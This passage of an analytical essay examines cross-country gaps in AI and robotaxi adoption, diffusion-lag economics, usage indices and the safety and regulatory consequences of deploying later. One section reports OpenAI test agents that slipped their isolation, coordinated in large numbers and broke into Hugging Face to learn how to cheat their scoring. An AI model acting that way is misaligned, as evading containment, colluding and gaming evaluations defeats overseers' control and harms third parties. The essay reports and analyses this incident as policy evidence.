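| France | Companies' choice of other markets, perhaps because of policy | Low |

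The American entry is the most certain, because Arizona had allowed driverless cars for two and a half years before Waymo opened its service. Britain is much harder to judge. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but ministers planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027, with small driverless pilots from spring 2026. That timetable suggests the law was the obstacle, but Uber and the British company Wayve still had drivers on board when they began carrying passengers in September (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). If the software still needs those drivers, an earlier law would have done little to bring driverless taxis to London sooner.

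Supply is the most common entry, and none of the five explanations predicts it directly. For years only a few companies could operate driverless taxis, and each could open only a few cities at a time. They started in their home countries, then went to places with high fares and cooperative governments. A country that met every other condition could still wait because a company in California or Guangzhou planned to launch elsewhere first. Laws and wages affect the order in which companies enter countries, so they matter even where they were not the last obstacle.

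Eight countries are too few to separate these causes statistically. A regression with one variable for each of the five explanations would have only two degrees of freedom left, so it would fit well almost regardless of which explanations were true. The cases are not independent either. Uber is a partner in Abu Dhabi, Zagreb, London, Madrid and Munich, so a single change in its strategy could have shifted the dates in all five cities.

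Comparing countries by their first city also favours those with many separate authorities. If each authority has a 5% chance of admitting robotaxis early, the chance that at least one of 50 American states does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A country where one national authority approves the vehicles has a 5% chance. Germany could be as open to robotaxis as the average American state and still get them years after the United States, because the US date is when they started in Arizona.

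## Whether national gaps are shrinking: the measured record

The robotaxi evidence covers one technology in eight countries, which is too little to show whether countries in general are catching up faster than they used to. Economists have much longer records for older technologies, and Microsoft and Anthropic now publish figures on AI use by country. These records suggest that new technologies reach late countries sooner than they once did, but that those countries still use them much less than early adopters do.

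Intensity of use has two parts, breadth and depth, which sometimes move in different directions. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and depth is how much each user does with it.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that they adopted newer ones sooner after invention. Comin and Mestieri later studied more technologies and also examined how intensively countries used them. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the record to recent digital and renewable energy technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper.

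| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average lag | Intensity of use in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | Not estimated separately |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | 47% of the Western level |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 | 41 years | 53% of the level in advanced economies |

Sorting technologies by age shows a trend toward shorter lags. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The fall from 45 to 41 years isn't a trend, because each figure averages old and new technologies over two centuries.

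The estimates also vary widely around the averages. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the lag at the 90th percentile was ten times the lag at the 10th, and the difference in intensity of use was eightfold.

### How economists estimate a date that nobody recorded

For many countries, nobody wrote down when the first tractor or telephone came into use. Economists infer the date from how fast use grew later. The basic equation is

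$$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D),$$

where $y$ is the logarithm of use in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the country's adoption lag. The logarithm on the right rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so fast growth is a sign of recent arrival.

If we ignore the long-run trend $\beta_2 t$ and set $\beta_3$ to 1, use of a machine invented in 1900 is proportional to the number of years since it arrived in a country. If it arrived in 1910, that number rises from 40 in 1950 to 50 in 1960, and use grows by a quarter. If it arrived in 1940, the number rises from 10 to 20, and use doubles. An economist who has figures only for 1950 and 1960 can therefore tell the two cases apart.

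Once the lag is known, comparing $\beta_1$ between countries gives the difference in intensity. But the estimates of the lag and $\beta_1$ depend on each other, so Fink and colleagues start with assumed lags, estimate the rest of the equation, adjust the lags to fit the data better, and repeat.

The method can make a late surge in use look like a late arrival, for example if a government lifts a heavy tax on a machine that people have used for decades. It also adjusts for income, because richer countries buy more of almost everything, so the 53% is smaller than the unadjusted gap in use per person. A country with a tenth of another's income per person and half its intensity of use would have about a twentieth as many telephones per person.

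Fink and colleagues also describe a simpler measure that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. It is the number of years since the United States used a technology as much as another country does now. In 1994, Vietnam had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind. Like other single-year comparisons, this measure doesn't show whether a country started using a technology late or uses it lightly.

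### Earlier arrival and lighter use

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags fell more in poor countries than in rich ones over the past two centuries, while the gap between them in intensity of use grew. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and in their model the differences in lags and intensity produce about 75% of that increase. Lags account for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and intensity for the divergence in the twentieth.

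If AI follows the twentieth-century pattern, it could reach every country quickly and still widen the income gap. Fink and colleagues also find that intensity of use has diverged for older technologies, but they see the first signs of convergence for those from after 2000 and suggest that digital innovations may narrow the gap.

However, the recent figures probably understate how far behind the latecomers are. A technology from after 2000 is at most about 25 years old, so nobody can have observed a 40-year lag yet. Countries that haven't started using it are also missing, because the estimates use the logarithm of usage, which is undefined at zero. Suppose the true lags of ten countries are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, which average 27.5. After 25 years, only the first five countries appear in the data, and their average is 15. Lags have probably fallen, since the internet and mobile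 phones reached most countries much faster than the telephone did, but perhaps by less than the measured drop from 50 years to 15 suggests.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft offers the widest comparison of how broadly people use AI in different countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put this share at 17.8% worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%, while the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

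AI adoption among the world's working-age population rose to 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and the United Arab Emirates reached 73.3%, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United States rose to 33.0% and stayed 21st, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft also compares the "Global North" (rich industrial countries) with the "Global South" (most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia). The latest regional figures below come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The first two columns cover half-years, and the last two cover quarters.

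| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% |

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the South's rate has stayed at 56–57% of the North's. Use has therefore grown almost equally fast in both, rising by about 5% in each in the latest quarter.

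A widening gap in points is also to be expected if the South were following the same path a few years later. Adoption of a new technology tends to trace an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few people are left to adopt it. While the leader is on the steep part, it pulls away from a follower still near the bottom. The gap closes later, when the leader runs out of new users.

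By these figures, the South is roughly two and a half years behind the North in breadth, though the true lag could easily be a year longer or shorter. The North's rate rose by about 0.44 points a month between the first and last periods. If it had risen at the same pace before the first period, it would have passed 16.2%, the South's current rate, around the end of 2023.

Individual countries can move much faster than their region. South Korea's rate rose by 15 points in a year to 40.6%, which lifted it from 18th place in late 2025 to 12th. Microsoft links part of the rise to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. It gives a similar explanation for Japan. On a common test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. The evidence is mostly that use rose around the time the models improved, and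 Japan introduced national AI policies in the same period. But if language was a large part of the obstacle, developers in California removed it for every Korean and Japanese user at once, whereas missing roads and power lines can't be supplied to a whole country at once.

Limited internet access is another obstacle. In the South, 65.7% of people have access, compared with 90.1% in the North. If the South had matched the North's level of access and its new internet users had taken up AI at the same rate as existing ones, its AI use would have been about 21% in the first quarter instead of 15.4%. That would have closed nearly half of the gap in AI use with the North.

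### What Microsoft's figures miss

Microsoft's measure of AI adoption counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI agents all day. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) notes that the latest edition covers 147 economies and describes the measure as tracking how many people use AI daily, though it doesn't require daily use. The measure has a minimum level of activity, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, not to time spent on AI.

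Microsoft collects the data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. These adjustments probably have a large effect on the estimates for countries where most people go online only by phone.

Microsoft gives countries with too little data for their own estimate a regional average, which hides any differences between them and their neighbours. Our World in Data adds that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft lists Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI use has grown fastest since early 2025, but the weak coverage makes their places on that list somewhat doubtful.

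National averages also hide gaps within countries, so Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduced estimates for US states and counties.

### How much each country uses Claude

Anthropic publishes an index that comes closer to measuring depth. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries Anthropic serves, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the first edition with country scores, from September 2025, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

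By this measure, Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per person as Indians did, while Microsoft's regional rates differ by less than a factor of two. The gap is larger partly because Anthropic counts conversations, so a person who has 100 of them adds 100 times as much as a person who tries Claude once. The American lead therefore comes partly from each user having more conversations, which may be why the United States ranks higher on this measure than on Microsoft's.

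Anthropic's later reports show little sign that national gaps are shrinking. The January 2026 report found no tendency for countries with low use to catch up. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in an earlier sample. Meanwhile, use was becoming more even across American states. Each sample covers about a week, so holidays or a new product could cause small changes.

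The index has different limitations from Microsoft's. It covers only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek. It excludes China's hundreds of millions of AI users because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. The country scores come from Anthropic's consumer app and leave out AI that firms build into their own systems, where much of the deepest use occurs. The index also gives every conversation equal weight, whether it saves a programmer a week or suggests a recipe.

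Because the index is relative, it can't show whether use is growing. If every country doubled its use of Claude, every score would stay the same. If one country doubled its use while the others tripled theirs, its score would fall.

### Catching up with a leader that keeps moving

A follower can fall further behind in how much it uses a technology while its lag in years gets shorter. A simple model shows how. Suppose the leading country's use, $F$, grows at rate $g$, and a follower closes a fixed share $k$ of its distance to the leader each year. In continuous time,

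$$\frac{dF}{dt} = gF, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = k(F - x),$$

where $x$ is the follower's use. Let $s = x/F$ be the follower's use as a share of the leader's. It changes according to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k - (k + g)s.$$

The share rises when it is below $k/(k+g)$ and falls when it is above, so it settles at that value. The lag, $T$, is the number of years since the leader used the technology as much as the follower does now. The leader's use $T$ years ago was $e^{-gT}$ times what it is today, so

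$$e^{-gT} = \frac{k}{k+g}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln(1 + g/k)}{g}.$$

The table shows the result for $k = 0.5$.

| Growth rate of the leader ($g$) | Leader's use after one year | Follower's level | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as high | 83% of the leader's | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 2.7 times as high | 33% | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 55 times as high | 11% | 0.5 years |

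When $g$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the lag falls from 1.8 years to 1.1, but the follower drops from 83% of the leader's level to 33%. The gap therefore shrinks when measured in years but widens when measured by the follower's use relative to the leader's.

This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $k$ for AI. But parts of the AI economy do grow as fast as in the last row. Microsoft reports that code changes linked to AI agents on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, grew 28-fold in the ten months to March 2026, a $g$ of about 4. That worldwide total started from almost nothing, and no country could keep growing at that rate for long.

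The follower's level relative to the leader's depends only on the ratio of $g$ to $k$. If $g$ rises tenfold, $k$ must also rise tenfold, to 5, for the follower to stay at 83% of the leader. People who expect gaps to shrink are therefore assuming that AI will speed up adoption in late countries at least as much as it speeds up the leaders. Agents that rewrite old software could raise $k$, but they also raise $g$, because the leaders have them too.

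The model fits depth better than breadth, because the number of tasks a country gives to AI can keep multiplying, but the share of people who use AI can't pass 100%. The model also assumes that every follower keeps moving towards the leader, but a country that bans a product has a $k$ of zero while the ban lasts.

### Different answers for software and robots

The gap in arrival times has shrunk most for software. A chatbot can become available in most of the world within months of its first release, and even in Europe delays have mostly lasted from a few months to 18 months. That is far shorter than the 15-year lag Fink and colleagues estimate for recent technologies. The exceptions are mostly countries that a government or company has deliberately cut off.

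The gap between the Global North and South in the share of people using AI software isn't shrinking yet. Usage has grown at about the same relative rate in both, so the gap in percentage points has widened. The South will probably start to catch up when the leading countries approach saturation. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that usage in the United Arab Emirates was 64.0% at the end of 2025. It reached 73.3% by the middle of 2026 and can rise by at most another 27 points. Growth has already slowed in Singapore and Norway, which each gained less than a point in the second quarter.

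The gap in depth of use is probably widening, though the evidence is much weaker. Anthropic's figures and the history of most technologies suggest this, and the newest agents cost far more to run than a chatbot. Counts of AI users don't capture the gap, because someone with a free account in Lagos and a programmer in San Francisco who runs dozens of agents each count as one user. Measuring it would require figures by country on hours of use, spending or completed work from all the large AI companies, and no such collection exists.

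For robots, the older record is probably a better guide than the record for chatbots, because someone has to buy, deliver and repair each machine. Robotaxis still show a lag of more than six years in much of Europe. South Korea's robot density, the number of robots per manufacturing worker, was about six times the world average in 2023, but this measure doesn't show how widely robots are spread across factories. A country where one factory has 1,000 robots has the same density as a country where 100 factories have ten each, if their manufacturing workforces are equal. Humanoids are still too rare for useful comparisons between countries.

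A country that gets a technology late may still come to use it heavily. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has probably overtaken the United States in robotaxis per person. A small, rich country can do this by buying a few hundred finished cars, but a large, poor one would need many thousands, and its lower fares would make each car harder to pay for.

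## Whether later deployment makes a country safer

A country that deploys a machine later can learn from its failures elsewhere. By the time robotaxis reach Paris, engineers in Phoenix and Wuhan will have spent years learning how they fail, and French officials will be able to read about those failures instead of experiencing them. On this view, a careful country may do well to wait. The opposing view is that people learn to handle AI mostly by using it, so a country that waits will face the dangers without the skills or defensive tools that early adopters have built up.

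Whether later deployment makes a country safer depends on the kind of harm. Accidents, over-reliance and breakdowns of automated services happen only where the technology is used. Cyberattacks, influence campaigns and AI systems that escape their operators' control can reach a country even if the AI is running elsewhere. A country that depends on foreign suppliers also faces the risk that a company or its government could cut off a service people have come to rely on.

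### The case for a buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading, because although the best model gets more expensive to train each year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this pace, matching a model that cost $100 million would cost $1 million four years later.

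Governments would then have to watch ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that nuclear controls have been enormously costly even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

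Toner would instead use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and the date when almost anyone can get it. During this time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train power grid operators, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from an attack. She supports delaying the open release of new capabilities, which lengthens the buffer, but warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

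Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a society can use this time to make a harmful use harder, limit the damage when someone attempts it anyway, or repair the damage afterwards. For example, a company can guard against fraudulent emails by hiding its staff's contact details, training staff to spot the emails, and planting false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust what he steals. Bernardi and colleagues also point to pedestrian accidents in Britain, which rose at first and then fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

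### Why waiting is not the same as preparing

Road safety also gives a reason to doubt that later deployment makes a country safer. Low-income countries got cars late and could have copied every remedy that richer countries had found. Yet the World Health Organization's 2018 report on road safety put their road death rate at 27.5 per 100,000 people, compared with 8.3 in high-income countries, although they had only about 1% of the world's vehicles. Older cars and more people on foot explain some of the difference. But knowing that speed limits save lives helps little without police to enforce them, and countries that get cars late still have to pay for ambulances.

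The same objection applies to Toner's list. Most of the measures need skilled people, and defensive software needs access to the best models. A late adopter is likely to be short of both.

Toner's buffer also lasts for a different period from a country's adoption lag. It ends when attackers get the capability, whereas the lag ends when the country's own people start using it. Let $P$ be the years a country needs to prepare, $L$ its adoption lag and $B$ the buffer before attackers have the capability. If the country starts preparing as soon as the capability exists, the years it spends unprepared are

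$$\max(0,\ P - L)\ \text{ for local harm}, \qquad \max(0,\ P - B)\ \text{ for cross-border harm}.$$

The table uses invented numbers and a buffer of one year.

| | Adoption lag | Years needed to prepare | Unprepared for local harm | Unprepared for cross-border harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Late adopter with equal skills | 6 | 3 | None | 2 years |
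| Late adopter with fewer skilled people | 6 | 5 | None | 4 years |

Late adoption protects a country from local harm but not from attacks from abroad. If it also leaves the country with fewer people who understand AI, it makes those attacks more dangerous.

Even the protection against local harm depends on the government preparing before the machines arrive. If it starts only when they arrive, it will be unprepared for the full three or five years, just as it would have been without the delay. The history of road deaths suggests that governments often start this late.

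### Accidents, breakdowns and over-reliance

Robotaxis are the clearest example of how later countries can learn from earlier ones. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Any government that admits robotaxis now can first ask a company to demonstrate what its cars do after a collision.

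A country that deploys later learns about faults found in earlier deployments, but it may be the first to encounter faults that appear under its own conditions. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent remote staff more requests to confirm what to do than the staff could answer quickly, and some cars blocked the streets. The problem took years to appear because San Francisco's power supply is reliable, but it matters even more in a city where the power fails every week.

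Waiting also makes a country less safe if the machine is safer than the person it replaces. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Suppose taxis in some country have 200 such crashes a year, and robotaxis could make half of the trips. Each year of delay would then lead to about 85 avoidable crashes. The 85% figure comes from the company and from American cities with good roads, so it may not hold elsewhere. Still, delaying a machine with this record probably increases total injuries, even though it prevents every robotaxi accident.

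Over-reliance is harder to observe. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that people in countries with low use of Claude were more likely to hand it complete tasks, while people in high-use countries more often worked through a task with it or used it to learn. The difference remained after controlling for the kinds of tasks people brought.

Someone who delegates a whole task may still check the result, so a higher rate of delegation is not direct evidence of over-reliance. But it is a reason to doubt that late adopters will use AI more cautiously. Their total exposure is still smaller because fewer people use AI. A country where 10% of people use AI and delegate half of their tasks delegates a much smaller share of its work than one where 70% use it and delegate 40%.

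### Attacks that need no local users

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated with each other. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the software that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

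This incident did not depend on any country's decision to deploy AI. The agents were taking part in a test at an American company, and a developer in a country with almost no AI users could still have had data on the platform. Some of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. Deploying later gives a country no buffer against a model like that, because it can do harm before its developer has offered it to anyone.

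Toner's argument doesn't cover such cases. She thinks societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but not to machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation will work with those machines. The investigation is also better evidence of how far such harm can reach than of how severe it can be, because Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and not the losses of Hugging Face's users.

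Influence campaigns don't require AI use in the target country either. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that both used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) names Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the Russian campaign's targets. The operators set up a fake research centre, recruited local people who apparently didn't know who was behind it, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

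OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but Russians running an influence campaign used it anyway, with software that hid their location. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. A newspaper reader in Bolivia could have come across one of these stories without using ChatGPT.

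It is less clear how much AI added to these campaigns. The research centre's local employees produced much of its material, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns but questions whether the campaigns change public opinion. A country's best defence may be newspapers that check their sources, and it can have those without adopting AI.

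Cyberattacks are different, because defenders gain a lot from having good AI themselves. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that was very good at hacking, organisations in most countries had to wait, but some of the benefit reached them anyway. If an American company finds and fixes a flaw in software used worldwide, a hospital in La Paz is safer as soon as it installs the update. But nobody abroad will fix flaws in software made only for that hospital.

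Strict national rules don't solve this problem either. Bernardi and colleagues expect that some countries will remain more permissive even if others require safeguards on AI models, and attackers can use models from the more permissive countries.

### Call-centre jobs and AI in other countries

People can also lose their jobs to AI in countries that hardly use it. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the Philippines loses those jobs no matter how slowly its own firms adopt AI.

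There is some sign that this has begun. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts call-centre employment worldwide 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in line with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

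People who leave these jobs rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about 11% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippine figures are more encouraging. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports industry association figures showing that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

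Both accounts could be true. The Philippines can gain jobs while the world loses them if companies close call centres in richer countries first. The figures also cover different periods and kinds of work, since the Philippine total includes back-office services. Growth in that total doesn't rule out harm from AI, because the industry might have grown faster without it. The association has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, though this target covers a broader industry that includes information technology. The Straits Times attributes the cut partly to the ambition of the old target, which required growth of almost 10% a year.

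How AI affects these jobs depends on how much extra work it brings in. The Straits Times cites research in which AI helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. A call centre with the same workload would then need about 13% fewer people ($1 - 1/1.15 \approx 0.13$), and would need 15% more work to keep them all. AI might bring in some of that work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI lowers language barriers. Fortune also reports that an early AI translation feature raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%.

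Keeping AI out of its own call centres would do little to protect the Philippines, because foreign clients could still buy chatbots and Philippine firms would miss out on productivity gains that might win them new contracts. Late adoption therefore probably raises this risk for a country that sells many services abroad, though it makes little difference for one that sells few.

### The Emirates and Bolivia

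The risks differ between an early adopter, such as the United Arab Emirates, and a late one, such as Bolivia. In the Emirates, almost three-quarters of working-age people use AI, and several hundred robotaxis are on the roads. Bengio and colleagues say AI use is probably below 10% in many countries in Bolivia's region.

| Risk | Emirates | Bolivia | Effect of deploying later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, over-reliance and breakdowns | High exposure | Low exposure | Reduces it, unless the machine is safer than the people it replaces |
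| Cyberattacks and AI systems out of control | Exposed, with better access to defensive tools | Exposed, probably with fewer skilled defenders | Leaves exposure alone and may weaken defences |
| Influence campaigns | Exposed | A target of the Russian campaign | Little or none |
| Loss of a foreign supplier | High exposure, to both American and Chinese suppliers | Low exposure for now | Postpones it, and may reduce it if more suppliers appear |

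The Emirates are dependent because they started early. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner mentioned reports that the country would get hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. American companies argue that China would supply the Emirates if the United States refused. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that China couldn't make the chips, and Toner agreed. If they are right, the Emirates have no other supplier for computing on this scale, and Washington can pressure them by withholding the next delivery. Their robotaxis rely on Chinese software, so Beijing could apply similar pressure by withholding updates.

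An American government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and users everywhere lost access to it for almost three weeks. A shutdown like that disrupts work most where people have come to rely on the model. It would hardly affect most offices in a country where few people use AI.

Bolivia's advantage here is temporary, because it will take on the same dependence when it adopts AI widely. It may have better choices by then. More companies will probably sell capable models, and open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad, may be good enough for most work. But waiting could leave Bolivia more dependent if by then it has too few engineers to run an open-weight model and has to rent a foreign service.

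A country's safety can also differ from its residents' safety. Toner described the Emirates as an autocracy that bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. For a dissident there, the most serious local risk may come from government AI that works as intended. The delay itself would protect that person more than any lessons the government learned from accidents in other countries.

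### Whether early adopters become testing grounds

The buffer argument depends on another country deploying first. Critics of early deployment accuse companies of deploying first in places with weak rules, so that people there bear the risk of products meant for richer markets.

The best-documented case of self-driving tests moving to a place with looser regulation happened within the United States. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the rules were much lighter. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they listed Arizona's insufficient oversight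 among the contributing factors.

Kenya's experience with Worldcoin is closer to what critics usually allege. The company, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and used early scans to train its software. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that during tests in Kenya and several other countries, Worldcoin had collected more personal data than it acknowledged and had failed to get meaningful consent. In 2023 many Kenyans queued for scans in return for digital tokens worth about $50. The government suspended the scans that August, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that the company had collected the data unlawfully. Worldcoin began offering its tokens to Americans that month. Kenya already had a data protection law, so the problem was enforcement.

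The usual reply is that places that take the risk first also gain first. Arizona also supports this view, since Phoenix became the first city where the public could ride in a taxi with nobody at the wheel, two and a half years after Herzberg's death. Rwanda, which began delivering blood by drone early, is a better example. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and co-authors found in 2022 that these deliveries were more than an hour faster than road transport and reduced the blood that expired in hospitals by 67%.

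The reply is strongest when the people who bear the risk also benefit. Rwandans lived under the drones' flight paths and also received the blood. Kenyans got about $50 each for helping to train a scanner that the company later used around the world. Herzberg was not a passenger and had not agreed to take part in a test. A gain for Phoenix as a whole doesn't answer a complaint on her behalf, although it does show that the city benefited from early deployment as well as bearing the risk.

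Countries that wait also learn less from early adopters with weak regulation. Later adopters could learn from the Tempe crash because federal investigators had the power to obtain Uber's data and published what they found. If a robotaxi kills someone in a country without such investigators, the company may be the only one that learns why.

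## What the gaps mean for who should regulate, and when

A robotaxi crash happens in a city that allowed robotaxis, and the authorities there can respond by setting stricter conditions. But an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can damage computers in countries whose governments had no say over the test. People who worry about different harms therefore want different governments to act. Some want the few countries with frontier developers to regulate development, and others want every country to regulate use within its borders. A third group thinks slow countries mainly need help adopting AI sooner, and a fourth wants governments to share approvals, incident reports and minimum standards.

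Governments could combine all four, but few have many people who can test an advanced model, so it matters where those people work first.

### Regulating the companies that build frontier models

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have addressed any danger from GPT-4 in those months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being tested at the time, and only a government with power over OpenAI could have required it to contain them better. Since only a few countries have companies like OpenAI, a few laws could cover most of the risk.

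Some American lawmakers have accepted this argument. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Days after the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

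The main objection is that everyone else would depend on two or three governments that have reasons to regulate their own companies lightly. The US and Chinese governments each fear that the other will get ahead, and neither answers to voters in countries such as Bolivia. When the US government did intervene, in June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to shut out foreigners, who had no way to appeal.

A threshold based on training cost also becomes less effective as it gets cheaper to match a given model, because a company could then build an equally capable one for less than $100 million and avoid the Kill Switch Act. An off switch also can't shut down copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that developers ranked above OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models on a coding leaderboard. Regulating developers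 may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a year or two without preventing it.

### How far European law reaches into foreign laboratories

The European Union is trying to regulate companies that are mostly based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, but this did not affect these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement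 Phase Begins* (2026).

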